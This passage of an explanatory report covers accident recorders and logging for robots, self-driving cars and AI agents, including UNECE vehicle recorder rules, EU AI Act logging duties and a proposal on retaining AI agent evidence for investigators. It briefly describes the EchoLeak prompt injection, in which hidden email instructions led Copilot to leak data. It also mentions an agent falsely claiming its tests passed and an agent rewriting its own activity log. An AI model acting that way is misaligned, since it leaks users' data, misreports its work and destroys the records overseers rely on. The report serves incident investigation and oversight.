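or about a hundred-thousandth of the 11 terabytes per hour from the cameras on the driverless research vehicle. Privacy is a harder problem. The recorder can also store sound clips and what people say to the robot, possibly in their own homes, and the draft does not specify who may read them. Designers can leave these fields out, but investigators then lose the best evidence of what the robot saw and heard.

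Winfield and colleagues report no tests of the draft in mock accident investigations. A useful test would stage accidents with known causes and compare investigators who had the records with those who did not.

### Two recorders in one car

SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) says that when a car drives itself, the driving system "could be the only witness of a collision event". Regulation 157 applies to systems that drive a car within its lane, and in some versions change lanes, while a person stays ready to take over. A car with such a system may have two recorders. The *event data recorder* stores how the car moved just before and during a crash. The *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD) stores when the system was in control and what important events occurred, even if there was no crash.

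UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the rules for event data recorders. The recorder saves an event if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, if a restraint such as an airbag fires, or if the car activates an external device that protects pedestrians. It has room for at least three events and, when an airbag fires, locks the record so that later events cannot overwrite it.

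Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, warn that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not trigger this recorder. Suppose that a car of mass M, travelling at speed v, hits a pedestrian of mass m and carries them along. By conservation of momentum, the car slows by

v × m / (M + m).

The Tempe car hit Elaine Herzberg at about 63 km/h. For a 2,000-kilogram car and a 75-kilogram pedestrian, that speed gives

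63 × 75 / 2,075 ≈ 2.3 km/h,

far below the threshold. Braking would not trigger the recorder either, since losing 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds takes a deceleration of about 15 m/s², and a car on a dry road can manage roughly 10. The third trigger helps only if the car has a device to protect pedestrians. Manufacturers may record more than the minimum, and Volvo's modules did keep data from the Tempe crash.

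The DSSAD does not depend on such a threshold. Regulation 157 requires it to record these events:

| Subject | Events |
|---|---|
| Control of the car | Activation; deactivation by the driver's switch, steering, accelerator or brake; reduction or suppression of the driver's input |
| Requests for the driver to take over | Each request and its reason: a planned or unplanned event, an unavailable, absent or unbelted driver, a system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator |
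| Emergencies | Start and end of an emergency manoeuvre; start of a minimum risk manoeuvre |
| Lane changes | Start, end or abandonment of a lane change; start and end of an intentional lane crossing |
| Failures | Severe failure of the lane-keeping system or of the vehicle |
| Collisions | A collision that the car detects; a trigger signal for the event data recorder |

The DSSAD needs to keep most of the lane-change entries only if something more serious, such as a collision, follows within 30 seconds. Every entry has a date, a reason where appropriate, and a time accurate to within one second. Investigators must also be able to tell which version of the software was running.

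These records would show who was driving but little about a faulty perception module. If the Tempe car had carried a DSSAD, it could have shown that the automated system was on, that the operator took the wheel and that the car hit something. It would have held none of the classifications or predicted paths that explained the crash, and probably no record of a failure, because the driving system never detected one. Regulation 160 requires a crash recorder to note that a sensor has failed, but this does not help with a unit like the one on Flight 72, which sent false data marked as valid.

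Regulation 157 requires "adequate protection against manipulation", such as an anti-tampering design, but it does not require the DSSAD to be a separate device or its log to be tamper-evident. The DSSAD must be able to signal to the driving system that it is working, which helps prevent a recorder failure from going unnoticed, but a compromised driving system could still send it false events.

The regulation does more to make the data accessible. Investigators must be able to read the DSSAD through the car's standard diagnostic port, even after a severe crash or a loss of power, and the manufacturer must provide instructions. If the Key Largo Tesla had had such a recorder, police could have checked whether Autopilot was on without taking the car's computers to a Tesla service centre.

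The DSSAD overwrites its oldest entries first. A note in the regulation mentions a proposed capacity of 2,500 timestamps for six months of driving, or about 14 a day. These records take far less storage than a stream of camera images because they leave out nearly everything the car perceived.

Both regulations include privacy protections. Regulation 160 excludes the driver's identity, the vehicle's identification number and location, and the date and time. When investigators retrieve the DSSAD's entries along with the crash data, national law can require the DSSAD to replace its dates and times with the number of seconds before the crash trigger. This preserves the order of events, but investigators need other evidence to prove which crash the record describes. EU legislation also requires manufacturers to protect the crash recorder's data against manipulation and make it available through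 the standard port.

### The 2026 rules for driverless cars

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force as a binding UN regulation. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to draft Regulation 185. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object.

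The new rules require the DSSAD to record more detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the drafting documents, the DSSAD must record when a car leaves the conditions its system was designed for, and how the system responds when it cannot continue normally. An event such as a collision also triggers a continuous recording of the car's movements and sensor information. A correction in April 2026 made images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

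This would have helped in both driverless car crashes. In Tempe, the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so the images would have covered the whole encounter. In San Francisco, images triggered by the impact would have covered about five of the seven seconds in which the Cruise taxi pulled forward, enough to show that it had moved again.

Images are also a check on a faulty perception module, as the forward video was in Tempe. They would be less reliable if an attacker controlled the cameras or the computer that relayed the images. The manufacturer may also have a reason to lose them. Chen and Hynd explain that a record showing the automated system in control can make the manufacturer liable instead of the person in the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UNECE's working party on automated vehicles agreed that the DSSAD's main purpose was to monitor safety and identify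 when the system was driving, but accepted that others could also use the data to decide liability.

Manufacturers can store the data on the car or elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that requires the data to be retrievable in either case, through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. Off-board storage protects the data from a fire or violent impact, but it would give the manufacturer control of the record, as in the Tesla data dispute, unless someone else received a copy.

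In March 2026, a UNECE group working on crash recorders chose to sample certain data ten times a second instead of twice. Industry representatives objected to the burden, while regulators argued that investigators needed the detail. At two samples a second, a car travelling at 43 mph moves nearly 10 metres between samples. The group was still discussing whether the DSSAD should record near misses.

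### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more general. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the article mostly lets the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) choose which events to record.

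It is specific only about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. For these systems, the log must include at least:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period. Both duties cover only the logs that the organisation controls, so a hospital whose supplier stores all the logs might have nothing to keep.

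These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the duties were due to start on 2 August. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026), which represents European leasing companies. The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review (2026). Cars are largely outside these articles because the EU regulates them under separate vehicle laws.

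In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were still drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard for AI system logging. Without such a standard, companies could comply with Article 12 in very different ways. One might save only the final decision and its time, while another might also save the input, the software version and every intermediate result.

The Act's value for investigating a faulty module therefore depends on what the provider chooses to log. The delivery robot's "class shadow" entry could satisfy Article 12 even if no image was saved to check it against. For a compromised module, the three articles require neither a recorder outside the system nor a tamper-evident log. The duty on both provider and deployer to keep logs could help indirectly. If each holds a copy, an investigator can compare them, and an attacker or a dishonest company would have to change both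 to hide the tampering.

The Act partly addresses the objection about trade secrets. Authorities can request the logs from a provider but must keep confidential business information secret. Regulators can therefore examine the logs without publishing them, but this provision does not give an injured person the same access.

The Act would probably not have covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It generally excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, and OpenAI was testing its agents, most of which ran on an unreleased model.

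### What AI agent developers should retain

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work out what evidence would reveal each one. They divide the causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action correctly.

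Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Public accounts describe the attack but do not establish whether the assistant mistook the instructions for a user's request, or recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the model's input, written reasoning and output, and records of changes to Microsoft's defences.

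Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping three kinds of information:

| Information | What the developer should keep | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of every model, filter and other component, with times and identifiers | Which component first went wrong |
| System documentation | Model version, training methods, settings and changes | Whether an update introduced the fault |
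| Tool information | Requests, replies, errors, permissions, and the tool's state before, during and after use | Whether the agent or its tool failed |

They would include less in an ordinary incident report. It would identify the model and tools and include a redacted log if necessary. Investigators could request more if the incident was serious.

Separate logs for each component help when one component is faulty. For example, the tool software's log can show that an agent falsely claimed its tests passed. Under the proposal, developers would also describe what an agent was probably trying to achieve with each tool request. That description would be an interpretation rather than a record, and letting the agent write it would be unwise.

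Investigators may also need to run the agent again. Ezell and colleagues recommend giving them access to the same model version, settings and surrounding software, if necessary on the company's premises. Such access could have helped METR at OpenAI, where the research model was no longer available. A rerun could show whether the model tends to repeat the behaviour, but not what it was computing during the original attack.

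The proposal would work less well if a component were compromised or the developer were dishonest. The developer would hold all three kinds of information, and the proposal does not include tamper-evident logs or a copy kept by an outside party. An agent that took over the computer storing its activity log could rewrite it, and investigators would depend on the developer to supply complete logs, as METR did with OpenAI.

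Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that developers could extend if an investigation needed more time, and longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. They cite as a model Anthropic's 2025 practice of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies.

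The Hugging Face attack shows why the extension matters. It ended on 13 July, so a strict 30-day limit would have erased the last transcripts by 12 August, three days before METR's last visit to OpenAI began.

The drawbacks of longer retention are that logs take up storage and can contain users' private messages, passwords and business secrets. Some customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases. They propose limiting who qualifies for such agreements, which could also reduce misuse. For other logs, they suggest anonymising user identifiers and redacting reports. But redaction could remove evidence of what caused an incident, such as a hidden instruction in a private email.

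Companies may also be unwilling to keep detailed records that could increase their legal liability. Ezell and colleagues want clearer laws and secure channels for sharing the data, but acknowledge that neither existed when they wrote. They also warn that the regulators allowed to see confidential logs may lack the skill to analyze them. Outside specialists could help, as METR did at OpenAI, if regulators had the power to send them in and the company could not decide what they examined or published.
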